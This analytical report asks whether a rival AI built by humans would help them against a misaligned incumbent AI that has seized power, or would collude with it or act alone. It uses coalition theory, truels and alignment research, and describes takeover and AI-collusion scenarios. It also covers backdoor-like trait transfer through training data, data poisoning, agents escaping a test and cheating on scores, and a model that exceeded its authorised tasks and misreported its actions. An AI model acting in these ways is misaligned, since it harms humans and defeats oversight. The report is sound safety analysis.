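# Would a Rival AI Built by Humans Help Them or Endanger Them Too?

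## The three parties and the question

The rival AI problem is a thought experiment in AI safety. Humans have built a powerful AI whose goals conflict with theirs, and they have lost control of it. It now holds most of the power in the world, including the computers, the factories and perhaps the weapons. Humans are still alive, and somewhere they still have the chips, electricity and know-how to build a second powerful AI, but they have no reliable way to make it share their goals. If they build it anyway, will it help them against the first AI, join the first AI against them, or side with neither?

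The scenario is hypothetical. No AI today has anything like such power. People own the data centres that AI systems run on, and people decide which systems to train, release or switch off. But the systems are improving quickly. In September 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said that its models "are getting superhuman in many of their capabilities", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). He was not a neutral source, since he had a new model to launch that week, and superhuman skill at many tasks falls far short of control over the world's industry and armies.

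In this report, the first AI is the incumbent and the second is the rival. A coalition is two of the three parties acting together against the third. Collusion is cooperation between AIs at the expense of the humans they ought to serve.

If humans knew how to align the rival, building it would be an easy decision. But their earlier attempt produced the incumbent, and this time they would be working in a hurry, with less equipment, and probably with a hostile AI watching for signs of the project.

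### How an AI can be capable and still want the wrong thing

An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* describes misalignment as a divergence between an AGI's goals and those of the people who create it. An AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work a person can.

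The gap can open because engineers do not write a modern AI's goals into it line by line. They use deep learning, in which engineers design a flexible structure and the data then shape it into one algorithm or another, as OpenAI (2015) explained in its founding announcement. Training keeps whatever scores well, but a score measures behaviour during training, and more than one goal can produce the same good behaviour. A system that wants to help people and a system that wants high marks from people may both be very good at helping, and they will look alike for as long as helping is the way to get high marks.

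Greater intelligence doesn't close the gap either. Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) gives the example of Google Maps, which has a simple job, years of refinement and millions of users, but still occasionally directs a driver over a cliff. Google patches the fault. A far smarter system with an equally odd drive might work out that its makers never meant it to have that drive, but still keep it and resist the patch. Alexander's analogy is that if aliens landed and said they had created humanity but accidentally left out the urge to eat our own children, few people would agree to have it added.

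Misalignment is also a matter of degree. Many possible AIs fall between one that fully shares human values and one that treats humans only as raw material. These partially aligned systems would give human interests some weight, but not enough for anyone to trust them with unchecked power. People disagree about how much that small weight would help humans. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit, in a way that survives as the AI grows more capable and reflects on its own values, is almost as hard as solving alignment outright. He grants that an AI might well end up caring slightly about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation of them and dispose of the originals.

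Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied under Soares's post that Soares overlooks how little an AI would give up by sparing humanity. He guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even a faint preference for human survival would outweigh the gain. He points out that human societies would willingly spend a larger share than that on protecting the environment, or on respecting gods they don't believe in. Neither man has experimental evidence for his view. Christiano's argument also depends on sparing humanity taking few resources, and he says a war between powerful AIs could make it take many more.

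### What the rival might do

Suppose first that the rival sides with humans. Humans start it up in a data centre that the incumbent does not control and show it recordings of the incumbent's network traffic. The rival finds the hidden commands the incumbent uses to run the power stations and tells the engineers how to cut them off. Humans recover the electricity grid, and in return they let the rival keep a share of the computers. The rival could do all this without caring about anyone. The hope is that an AI misaligned with humans is probably misaligned with other AIs too, so humans could arrange for each AI to gain by turning on the other.

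*A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* describes that hope and argues against it with an analogy in which the rival sides with the incumbent. Two industrial nations both plan to colonise the land of a pre-industrial tribe. The nations hate each other far more than they dislike the tribe, so a clever tribesman who knows the land offers each of them help against the other in exchange for protection. But the two nations' envoys meet each other much more often than either meets him. They share a history and tacit understandings that he cannot follow, and each side knows that he has been courting the other. The side he favours uses his offer as leverage in its negotiations with the other side. The other side then makes a counter-offer better than any he could make, and the two conspire against him.

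This can happen without any loyalty between the colonisers, as long as they communicate better with each other than either does with the tribe. AIs that can inspect each other's code might communicate very well. But this is a story, and its ending was chosen by its author. In a real case, Siam kept its independence between British Burma and French Indochina, though it gave up a good deal of territory to do so.

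The rival could instead pursue its own ends, copying itself onto computers abroad and racing the other AI for chips, metal and electricity. Neither AI need be hostile to the farmers whose fields it covers with solar panels, or to the city whose power it diverts. In his reply to Soares, Christiano rates this kind of conflict as the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Sparing humans takes time. A delay of a few days makes almost no difference to a civilisation as a whole, but an AI that moves a few days faster than its enemy can take a much larger share of everything.

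These courses can also follow one another. A rival might work loyally with humans while the incumbent is the stronger party, then abandon them once the incumbent is defeated.

### A threat and a promise

Humans in this position have little to bargain with, and the ability to build a rival may be their best leverage. They can threaten to build the rival unless the incumbent treats them better, or promise not to build it if the incumbent does. Whether either approach works depends on what the rival would do.

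In bargaining theory, a party's disagreement outcome is what it gets if bargaining fails. Someone selling a car who has a firm offer of £5,000 from a neighbour has a disagreement outcome of £5,000, and has no reason to accept less from anyone else.

A threat is credible if the party making it would prefer to carry it out if the occasion arose. A customer's threat to buy the same fridge from a cheaper shop across the road is credible. A father's threat to cancel the holiday if his children keep squabbling usually isn't, because he has paid for the holiday and wants it too.

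So the threat to build a rival works only if humans are willing to carry it out and the incumbent would be worse off if they did. Neither condition holds if the rival would promptly join the incumbent, because the incumbent would gain a partner and humans would face a second enemy. Even when both conditions hold, the threat may backfire, since the incumbent can preempt it by removing humans' ability to build a rival before anyone uses it. Soares lists the danger of a human-built competitor among the reasons an AI would kill humans.

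Promises face a different difficulty, called a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. Suppose a homeowner wants a new roof and a roofer wants the job, but he asks for the whole price in advance. Once she pays, he would gain by disappearing. The homeowner can see this, so she doesn't hire him. Roofers and homeowners can get past this problem with courts, deposits and reputations, but no court has authority over both humans and an incumbent AI.

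A promise is self-enforcing if the person making it has reason to keep it even when no one can punish a breach. For example, if a guest with a severe peanut allergy promises not to touch the peanut butter while his hosts are out, they can believe him although nobody will check. Humans who dread the rival are in the same position when they promise not to build it. The worse they expect the rival to treat them, the easier it is for the incumbent to believe them.

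Both moves therefore depend on one quantity, the value of building, or G for short. It is the expected outcome for humans if they build the rival: take each thing the rival might do, multiply its probability by how good the result would be for humans, and add up the products. Some invented numbers show how it works. Let 0 stand for extinction and 100 for a full human recovery. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the rival sides with humans, which is worth 80 to them, a 50% chance that it joins the incumbent, worth 0, and a 30% chance that it pursues its own ends, worth 10. Then

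G = (0.2 × 80) + (0.5 × 0) + (0.3 × 10) = 19.

If the incumbent leaves humans with 10 when there is no deal, they do better by building, which gives them 19, so they would carry out their threat to build; if it leaves them with 25, they are bluffing. Now suppose that the incumbent offers a deal worth 30 in exchange for a promise not to build. Humans who accept it would lose by breaking their word, since building would give them only 19, so the promise needs no outside enforcement. A single value of G can therefore make both the threat and the promise credible, if it is more than humans get without a deal and less than they get with one.

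A friendlier rival would upset this. Raise the chance that it sides with humans to 60%, and lower the chance that it joins the incumbent to 10%, and G rises to 51. Humans are now even readier to carry out the threat, but a deal worth 30 no longer holds them, because they would do better to take what the incumbent gives and then build anyway. (The sums treat humanity as a single decision-maker, which is generous.)

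### Where the question came from

OpenAI was founded partly in the hope that AIs might hold one another in check. Its founding statement, of 11 December 2015, called for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". OpenAI's co-chairs, Altman and Elon Musk, explained why in an interview with the technology journalist Steven Levy, which Alexander's essay quotes at length. Musk thought many AIs would probably be better than a few. Levy asked whether the plan would also empower a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and he expected "many, many AIs" to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He worried instead about a single AI, vastly more powerful than anything else, going wrong with nothing to counteract it.

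Alexander published two objections six days after the announcement. The first concerned what he calls a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly the intelligence of a cow to far beyond the human level within weeks. Giving everyone their own AI would then be useless, because there would be hardly any time in which anybody "has" one. The second was that Levy, Musk and Altman had all talked about who would use a superhuman AI, as though it were an appliance, when the hard part was building one that anybody could control.

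He put the point as a parable. People in the 1920s fear that one nation will monopolise the uranium bomb, so they invent a bomb that anyone can make from the parts of a Model T Ford and post the instructions to every household. Unless the builder gets it exactly right, the new bomb explodes on the workbench and destroys the hemisphere. A rival AI that humans cannot reliably align is like this bomb. In the rival AI problem, however, the threat that the builders want to counter already exists, so not building a rival is also unsafe.

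Neither of Alexander's objections was that the AIs might combine. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, came closer to that worry in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016). He observed that having many AIs does not guarantee that any of them will act for humans, just as the existence of many competing modern humans did little for the other hominid species that once lived beside them. AIs made from the same template might all share the same flaw. They might also have better ways to coordinate than humans do, and even if they balanced one another for a time, a single AI or a coalition of them could end the balance with a technological breakthrough. When Krakovna reviewed the debate in *Clopen AI* in August 2016, the AI safety community was still divided over how open AI research should be.

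That debate was about whether to publish research, and it pictured AIs developing side by side, with no incumbent in charge. The worry that AIs might combine continued after it. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) notes that the checks and balances of the US constitution work only because politicians have a limited ability to collude. It argues that AIs will have better tools for cooperation and will probably use them more with each other than with humans. The possible outcomes range from AIs restraining one another, as Altman had hoped, to AIs behaving towards humans like a single unchecked government with little need of its subjects. The post places the likely outcome somewhere in between, but leaves open which extreme it is closer to and calls that "a fairly scary uncertainty".

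## What a hastily built rival would want

Whether two AIs restrain each other or join forces depends first on their goals. Humans can't reliably choose the rival's goals, but they can choose whether to copy the incumbent and try to turn the copy against the original, revive an older model, or train a new one from scratch.

### Three ways to get a rival

The quickest way to build a rival is to copy the incumbent. What a modern AI has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a stolen or forgotten copy of the incumbent's weights could start a second incumbent, which programmers would call a fork. The fork would begin as capable as the incumbent was when the weights were copied, but it would have far fewer computers to run on.

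Unfortunately, the fork would also begin with the incumbent's goals. If the incumbent wants to cover the planet in data centres, so does the fork, and it has no reason to stop the incumbent. The exception is an AI that cares mainly about itself, for example about its own survival, because two copies of it would each put themselves first and couldn't both get what they want. Either way, the fork cares no more about humans than the incumbent does. Humans could go back to a checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training, and hope that it predates whatever went wrong. But they would have to know when that was, and then finish the training without repeating the mistake.

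Reviving an older model avoids that problem. Old models are easy to find because some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. These open-weight models are not far behind the best closed models, whose weights stay private. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the gap had averaged four months since January. That gap came to 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

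Skill at hacking would matter more than general ability in a fight against an AI that runs on computers. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open and closed models on this skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones. On short tasks, the best open model tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The simulated networks had no active defenders, while the incumbent's certainly would. AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other skills from these tests.

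Newer figures are a little less favourable to open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of 6 to 7 months on cyber tasks in October 2026, and about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, a newer open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at offensive hacking.

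These gaps are all between models that companies have released. An incumbent that controlled the world's data centres would keep improving, and the gap would widen every week that humans waited. A weaker AI can still help somewhat with defence. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that in 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. But those agents were trying to complete an assignment and had no plan to take over the company or the world.

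An older model's goals probably match the incumbent's less closely than a fork's do, especially if a different company trained it. People may also have used it for a year without disaster. But it had no chance to seize power in that year, and it may have behaved well only because it couldn't get away with anything else. Weaker models also aren't always better aligned. In 2026, Anthropic found its mid-sized Claude Sonnet 5 better aligned on most measures than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but less well aligned than the company's more capable recent models.

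Humans would at least be able to get an open model to fight. AISI notes that anyone with a model's weights can often easily undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and the open models AISI tested rarely refused anyway. But the incumbent can download the same weights and practice against them as often as it likes.

The third route, training a new model, gives humans the most say over the rival's goals in principle. The rival's strength would depend mainly on how many chips they have left. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, though it labels that figure speculative. Kimi K2.5, an open model that Moonshot released less than six months later, scored 148 on Epoch's index against GPT-5's 150, with about an eleventh of the computation. Humans with a small part of the incumbent's hardware might therefore build something close to the best model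 of the previous year. Whether the rival cared about them would depend on whether their alignment methods worked.

### Why one failure predicts another

When a loaf fails to rise, the baker may have left it in a draught, or the yeast may be dead, in which case every loaf made from the same packet will fail too. She can't tell which it was from one flat loaf, but she ought to be suspicious of the yeast.

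A misaligned AI is the same kind of evidence about the methods that produced it. The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that before they build any powerful AI, humans think there is a 50% chance that their methods are sound, in which case 80% of AIs come out aligned. If the methods are unsound, only 10% do. The chance that the first AI is aligned is then

(0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.45.

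Now the first AI turns out misaligned. Picture a hundred worlds at the start, fifty with sound methods and fifty with unsound ones. The first AI is misaligned in 10 of the fifty sound worlds and in 45 of the fifty unsound ones, which makes 55 in all. Humans who find themselves in one of those 55 worlds have only a 10 in 55 chance, or 18%, that their methods are sound. The chance that a second AI comes out aligned is

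(10/55 × 0.8) + (45/55 × 0.1) ≈ 0.23.

The chance of success has halved before anyone has started work on the second AI. If that one fails too, the chance for a third is about 13%. The chance would have stayed at 45% if the failures were independent, like coin tosses.

The 23% figure applies if humans work as carefully as they did the first time and nobody tries to stop them. If haste halves the success rate of sound and unsound methods alike, because humans skip tests and train on whatever data they have, the figure falls to about 11%. If the incumbent also ruins one build in three, perhaps by slipping altered text into the training data or bribing an engineer, it falls to about 8%.

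However, humans may have learned from their failure. They know that their old approach can produce an AI that seizes power, and they may still have the records of its training. They also know which safety tests it passed, and so which tests not to trust. Suppose this gives them an even chance of finding the fault and making unsound methods sound. Without haste or interference, the chance of an aligned rival would rise from 23% to 51%, which is better than the 45% they started with. With both haste and interference, it would be about 17%. Without either, they would need about a 39% chance of a successful repair to get back to 45%, so their prospects depend heavily on how well they understand what went wrong.

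A misaligned rival won't necessarily want what the incumbent wants. Two students who crammed from the same bad textbook will both do poorly, but they may give different wrong answers. Their answers are more likely to match if one copied from the other. An AI can also pick up another AI's traits, in a way that is much harder to spot than a student's copying.

### How traits pass through training data

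Humans would struggle to keep the incumbent's writing out of the rival's training data, because the incumbent might have written a good part of the internet by the time they started. They might even use its writing on purpose, since training a model on a stronger model's answers, called distillation, is a common shortcut. Deleting everything sinister from the data may not be enough.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats. They then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers and discard any reply that contains more than numbers and separators. They train a second model, the student, on the remaining numbers. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but when the experimenters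 ask for its favourite animal, it sometimes replies "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" When Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with wolves, the share of the student's answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 9% to 50% in one set-up.

Cloud and colleagues found that this worked only when teacher and student were built from the same base model, the general-purpose model that developers later train into a finished product. A preference for owls did not pass from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a model in Alibaba's Qwen family, for instance. Their explanation was that two copies of one network begin with identical weights, so any adjustment that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's tends to make the rest of the student more like the teacher too. In a network with different weights, training on the same numbers changes the model in some other way.

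Later experiments mostly agree that the shared base matters, but not on whether it is essential. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, another family of models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find some transfer between unrelated models, though usually very little. Among students that favoured the teacher's animal more than any student in a comparison group did, the typical gain in the probability of naming that animal was 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model. When the two had started from different weights and read their training data in a different order, the typical gain was less than one point, although the largest was 61.

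More worrying habits than a fondness for owls can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, started with a teacher that cheated at computer chess by hacking the game. Students trained only on its number lists tried to hack in 58% of games, against 11% for the same model without that training. In another experiment, the researchers passed on part of a hidden rule to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. An incumbent could use a rule like that to make a rival behave well until it saw a certain signal. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment can pass to a student even when the student writes all the text and the teacher only scores it.

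It is unclear how far these results apply to a powerful AI's deepest goals. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that when an owl-loving teacher produces an owl-loving student, the experiment can't show whether the student has acquired the preference or the concept of owls has merely become more prominent in it. Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their experiments it usually faded when they changed the instructions the student saw, and vanished when they retrained all of the student's weights instead of adding a small set of new ones. Tang and colleagues did get transfer after retraining all the weights, but in a far smaller model.

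This is one more reason for humans choosing a rival to avoid a fork of the incumbent. A fork shares the incumbent's base model, so it would be the easiest rival for the incumbent to influence through data. A model from an unrelated family would be harder to influence this way, but if the incumbent was itself built from published weights, a model that seems unrelated may be closely related to it.

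### How reliably developers align models now

Current methods fall between the sound and unsound methods in the illustration. They reduce many of the faults that developers can measure, but new models still have unintended faults.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) has the best news for anyone building in a hurry. The paper describes an experiment in which AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten known faults in small open models, including deception, power seeking and flattery. For each fault, five agents spent up to two days reading the research literature, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing their results. Each test took about half an hour of training on a single chip. The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults, and the gains held up on tests the agents had never seen and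 on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also beat the best ideas of 28 experienced human researchers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas, while each winning method from the agents was the best of roughly 150.

Chen and colleagues also had a slightly weaker AI align a stronger one, which is roughly what humans would attempt if they trusted their old model but not their new one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 brought its alignment score to 65% in about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples. The version Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72%.

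Sixty hours is fast enough for an emergency. But the agents could work only on faults they had a test for, and if the incumbent took over despite its makers' tests, its worst fault was one those tests missed. Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model for another chance at a higher score. An automated researcher that secretly favoured the incumbent would try harder to avoid detection than these agents did.

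Developers' assessments of their own best models are fairly reassuring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reports no new concerning alignment properties and says the company had judged the alignment risk from Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model, to be very low. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes another part of that rating, which put the risk higher than for models Anthropic released before Mythos Preview. Anthropic was also assessing its own models, and a low risk rating doesn't show that a model has good goals, because a model with bad goals can also pose little risk if people watch it closely or if it can't do much damage.

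OpenAI had a worse result two months later. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it because it was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model was better at finishing its work instead of giving up early, and that OpenAI finds it hard to encourage that persistence while keeping a model within its limits.

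These faults are more like an overeager employee's than an enemy's. If a rushed rival went wrong in the same way, it would be partially aligned. It would be willing to help humans, but liable to exceed their instructions and then mislead them about it. Those faults might be tolerable in an office assistant, but they would be more dangerous in a rival, which would need to be powerful enough to fight the incumbent.

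OpenAI plans to keep the same base model, look for the root cause of the deception and then retrain with rewards for the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Humans who had lost control of an AI would attempt roughly the same repair. OpenAI has its staff, its computers and the faulty model at hand, yet it did not know the cause when it announced the cancellation. An even chance of a successful repair therefore looks optimistic for people in hiding with a few salvaged chips.

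OpenAI also gave up only a product launch when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Humans who shelved a rival would leave the incumbent in power, so they would be under pressure to switch on a model that a careful company would reject. Even a model that passed every test would be hard to trust, because the incumbent might have tampered with the tests or filled the training data with advice on how to pass them.

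## Whom a self-interested rival would side with

A rival whose alignment has also failed might care nothing for humans and want as much power and as many resources as it can get. It might still help humans if doing so gained it more than the alternatives.

### Three parties of unequal strength

In 1956 the sociologist Theodore Caplow asked which two of three unequal parties will team up. As Shenoy explains in *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (1978), Caplow assumed that everyone wants to control as many of the others as possible, that a stronger party can control a weaker one, and that allies' strengths add up. He also assumed that if a strong party tries to force a weak one into a bad alliance, the weak one will join a better alliance against it. He worked out the likely alliances in six kinds of trio from relative strength alone, and added two more kinds in 1959.

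One of these trios has three unequal members, the strongest of which is weaker than the other two combined. In this case, the incumbent AI would be the strongest, the rival second and humans the weakest. If the rival joins the incumbent, the two will control humans, but the incumbent will control the rival. If the rival joins humans, it will be the senior partner in an alliance that controls the incumbent. Caplow therefore thought that the middle party had no incentive to join the strongest and a very strong incentive to join the weakest. He ruled out only an alliance between the two strongest parties, which here would be the alliance between the AIs that humans fear.

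He left open which of the two stronger parties the weakest would join. William Gamson, another sociologist, suggested an answer in 1961. He thought that allies expect to divide the winnings in proportion to what each brings, so everyone looks for the smallest alliance that can still win. The political scientist William Riker argued in 1962 for a similar rule, that winners take on no more partners than they need because every extra partner wants a share.

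In an invented example, the incumbent has a strength of 5, the rival 4 and humans 2. The stronger side always wins, and allies split the winnings in proportion to their strength. The rival and humans have a combined strength of 6, enough to beat the incumbent, and the rival gets 4/6 of the winnings, or 67%. It would get only 4/9, or 44%, if it joined the incumbent, so it prefers humans. Humans also prefer the rival, because they get 33% with it and 29% with the incumbent.

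If humans' strength falls to 0.5, perhaps because the incumbent has seized their last large power stations, they and the rival together have only 4.5 and can't win. The rival's best hope is then to settle with the incumbent. But the incumbent is now stronger than the other two combined, and Caplow expected no alliance in such a trio unless a weaker party found some outside means of persuading the strongest. The rival can offer to spare the incumbent a war. If the incumbent is sure to win, but the war would wreck 30% of the chips and factories it wants, it gains from any settlement that gives the rival less than 30%. The rival would therefore get less than its proportional 44%, and it would get nothing if it were too weak to do much damage.

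Finally, if humans stay at 0.5 and the rival rises to 6, the rival is stronger than the incumbent and humans combined. A partner would then only take a share of what the rival could win alone.

| Incumbent | Rival | Humans | Rival's share with humans | Rival's share with the incumbent | Rival's best course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 67% | 44% | Side with humans |
| 5 | 4 | 0.5 | Nothing, since they lose | At most 44% | Settle with the incumbent |
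| 5 | 6 | 0.5 | 92% | 55% | Act alone and take everything |

A purely selfish rival could do any of the three things humans wonder about, depending only on how strong humans and the two AIs are. It needs humans only if the gap in strength between the two AIs is smaller than the strength humans can add. If the other AI has a strength of 5 and humans have 2, a rival between 3 and 7 needs them. If humans have 0.5, the range shrinks to between 4.5 and 5.5.

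Humans wouldn't want a rival from the upper part of that range. If the rival has 6 and humans have 2, humans would get 25% by joining it and 29% by joining the incumbent, so under Gamson's rule they should help the incumbent against the AI they have just built. The best rival for humans is a little weaker than the incumbent and stays that way. But a rival built in a hurry from an old model might never reach 3, and one that did would have no reason to stop at 5.

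The 67% also assumes that the alliance with humans is certain to win without losses, but a six-to-five advantage is far from a guarantee of victory. If the rival can count on 44% by joining the incumbent, siding with humans is better only if their alliance has more than a two-in-three chance of winning, since two-thirds of 67% is 44%. Even if victory were certain, a war that destroyed a third of the spoils would leave the rival no better off than a deal with the incumbent. But the rival may not keep its 44% for long if a stronger partner can take it back, which is why Caplow's middle party avoids the strongest party.

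### A duel with three sides

Humans might also do well by joining nobody. The usual illustration is a puzzle about a three-way duel, which game theorists call a truel. Ann hits her target a third of the time, Ben two-thirds of the time, and Cal always. They shoot in that order, round after round, until only one is left. Where should Ann aim her first shot?

The answer in Futility Closet (2010), a website of puzzles and curiosities, is that Ann should shoot at nobody. If she kills Ben, Cal will kill her. If she kills Cal, Ben shoots next and has a 6/7 chance of beating her. But if she fires into the air, Ben will shoot at Cal, who would otherwise kill him. One of the two men will soon be dead, and Ann will have the first shot at the other.

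Ferguson, in *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, gives a formula for the two-person duel that follows. A player with hit rate x who shoots first against an opponent with hit rate y wins with probability x / (x + y − xy). Ann therefore has a 3/7 chance against Ben and a 1/3 chance against Cal. Ben's first shot kills Cal two-thirds of the time, so Ann's overall chance of survival is

(2/3 × 3/7) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 25/63,

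or about 40%. Ben's chance is 24/63, about 38%. Cal never misses and has the worst chance of the three, 14/63 or about 22%, because he is the one Ben has to shoot at. If Ann had aimed at Cal instead of the sky, her own chance would have been about 31%.

The advantage of being weak doesn't depend on these exact rules. Ferguson describes a version in which chance decides who shoots next. The weakest player should then fire at the strongest instead of into the air, but may still be the most likely to win. With hit rates of 80%, 60% and 40%, the weakest wins 37% of the time and the strongest 30%. Ferguson also lets the players choose their own hit rates, one after another. The last to choose does best by picking a rate just below the lowest so far, which gives a 5/12 chance of winning.

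D. Marc Kilgour and Steven Brams surveyed many versions of the truel in their 1997 article "The Truel". According to *Truel in the Sun* (2020), they found that a slight change in the rules, such as a different number of rounds, can change the best strategy. The findings that held up well included the weakness of being the best shot and "the fragility of pacts".

If humans are Ann, they should stay out of the way while the incumbent and the rival fight, but only under the puzzle's assumption that Ben and Cal make no deal. If Ben and Cal agree to kill Ann first and fight each other afterwards, her best move is to shoot at Cal, and her chance of survival falls to 1/21, or about 5%. Ben's chance rises from 38% to 43% and Cal's from 22% to 52%, so both want the deal.

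But neither Ben nor Cal wants to keep the deal. If Ann misses and Ben shoots at her as agreed, he has a 22% chance of surviving the whole duel, compared with 38% if he shoots at Cal instead. Cal is just as unreliable, because if his turn comes while all three are alive, shooting Ben doubles his chance from a third to two-thirds. Ann is therefore fairly safe unless somebody can enforce the deal, in which case she is in serious danger.

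*Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels* (Bossert, Brams and Kilgour, 2000) studies enforceable deals in three-way duels between players who never miss. Each player wants above all to survive, and then wants as few others as possible to survive. If one opponent has to survive, each player also has a preference about which one. Suppose the two AIs dislike each other more than they dislike humans, as the colonising nations disliked each other more than the tribe. If the players take turns for at least two rounds and can't make binding agreements, only humans survive. If they can make binding agreements and one of the AIs shoots first, humans lose this advantage. Either that AI is the only survivor, or no outcome is stable because some player or pair could always do better.

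These players are unusually eager to kill, whereas an AI that only wanted resources might not care how many others survived. Bossert and colleagues also found that when the players act at the same moment, a binding agreement to hold fire is stable and all three survive. Even without enforcement, players have some reason to keep the agreement, because one who kills an opponent then has to fight a duel with the other.

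The two stronger players can sometimes cooperate without an agreement. If Ben and Cal both keep passing, Ann may have to shoot at someone or see the game end with no winner. When the hit rates are 80%, 90% and 100% and the weakest player goes last, there is a set of strategies in which the two better shots hold their fire at first for this reason, and no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Under these strategies, the best shot survives about 75% of the time and the weakest about 8%. So even if humans cut off all communication between the two AIs, each might guess what the other was waiting for.

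The puzzle also assumes that Ann is safe as long as nobody aims at her. If every shot between Ben and Cal had a one-in-five chance of killing her by accident, her chances would fall from 40% to about 30%. Humans would be more exposed to accidental harm than Ann is, because they depend on the power stations, ports and cables that the AIs would be attacking.

### What humans could bring

The worked example represented human strength as a number. Most people would add nothing to it, however willing they were to help, because a war between AIs might consist largely of hacking, which they can't do. Humans' value to the rival depends on whether they have something it needs and can't easily get without them.

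Chips and electricity are the most obvious things humans can contribute. The rival will probably start in a human data centre, and each extra chip lets it run more copies of itself or think for longer. These resources decide the outcome if the two AIs are nearly equal, or if the incumbent can't reach the human machines. But a data centre is easy to steal from the inside. If the rival takes over the door locks, the cooling and the software, its strength goes from 4 to 6 without its having to give a partner anything in return. Humans can bargain with hardware only while they can withhold it, for example by posting engineers at the circuit breakers.

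Physical labour is harder to steal. When a transformer burns out, someone has to drive a new one to the substation and bolt it down. Until robots can do such work, an AI that depends on unwilling people has to watch them constantly, because a resentful welder can do a lot of damage with one bad joint. Labour would matter most early on, before either AI has many robots. If workers changed sides, the incumbent would lose their labour and the rival would gain it. Suppose the incumbent has 5 units of strength and the rival has 4, and 1 of the incumbent's units comes from the people who run its power stations. If they go to work for the rival, the incumbent falls to 4 and the rival rises to 5.

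A human's legal standing is useful to a rival AI only while courts and banks still function. A human can sign a lease, own a company and order fuel from a supplier who wouldn't knowingly sell to a runaway AI. This could help the rival a great deal against an incumbent that controlled most of the economy but still had to deal with independent governments. It wouldn't help at all against an incumbent that had already replaced those governments.

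Local knowledge could decide a single battle. For example, a retired engineer may remember that the gates of a certain dam still open with a hand crank, which no hacker can disable. But once she tells the rival about the crank, it no longer needs her. So humans would do better to offer a service the rival needs every week, such as repairing its generators.

### Balancing and bandwagoning

Governments face a similar choice when one state grows much stronger than its neighbours. Scholars of international relations say that a state balances if it joins the weaker side and bandwagons if it joins the stronger one. Kenneth Waltz argued in 1979 that states free to choose usually balance, because the stronger side is the one that threatens them. A rival AI that reasoned the same way would side with humans against a stronger AI.

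Stephen Walt amended the theory in 1987. He argued that states balance against threats, and that how threatening a state is depends on its power, but also on how close it is, how well its forces are suited to attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. After 1945 Western Europe allied with the United States, the stronger of the two superpowers, because the Soviet army was much nearer.

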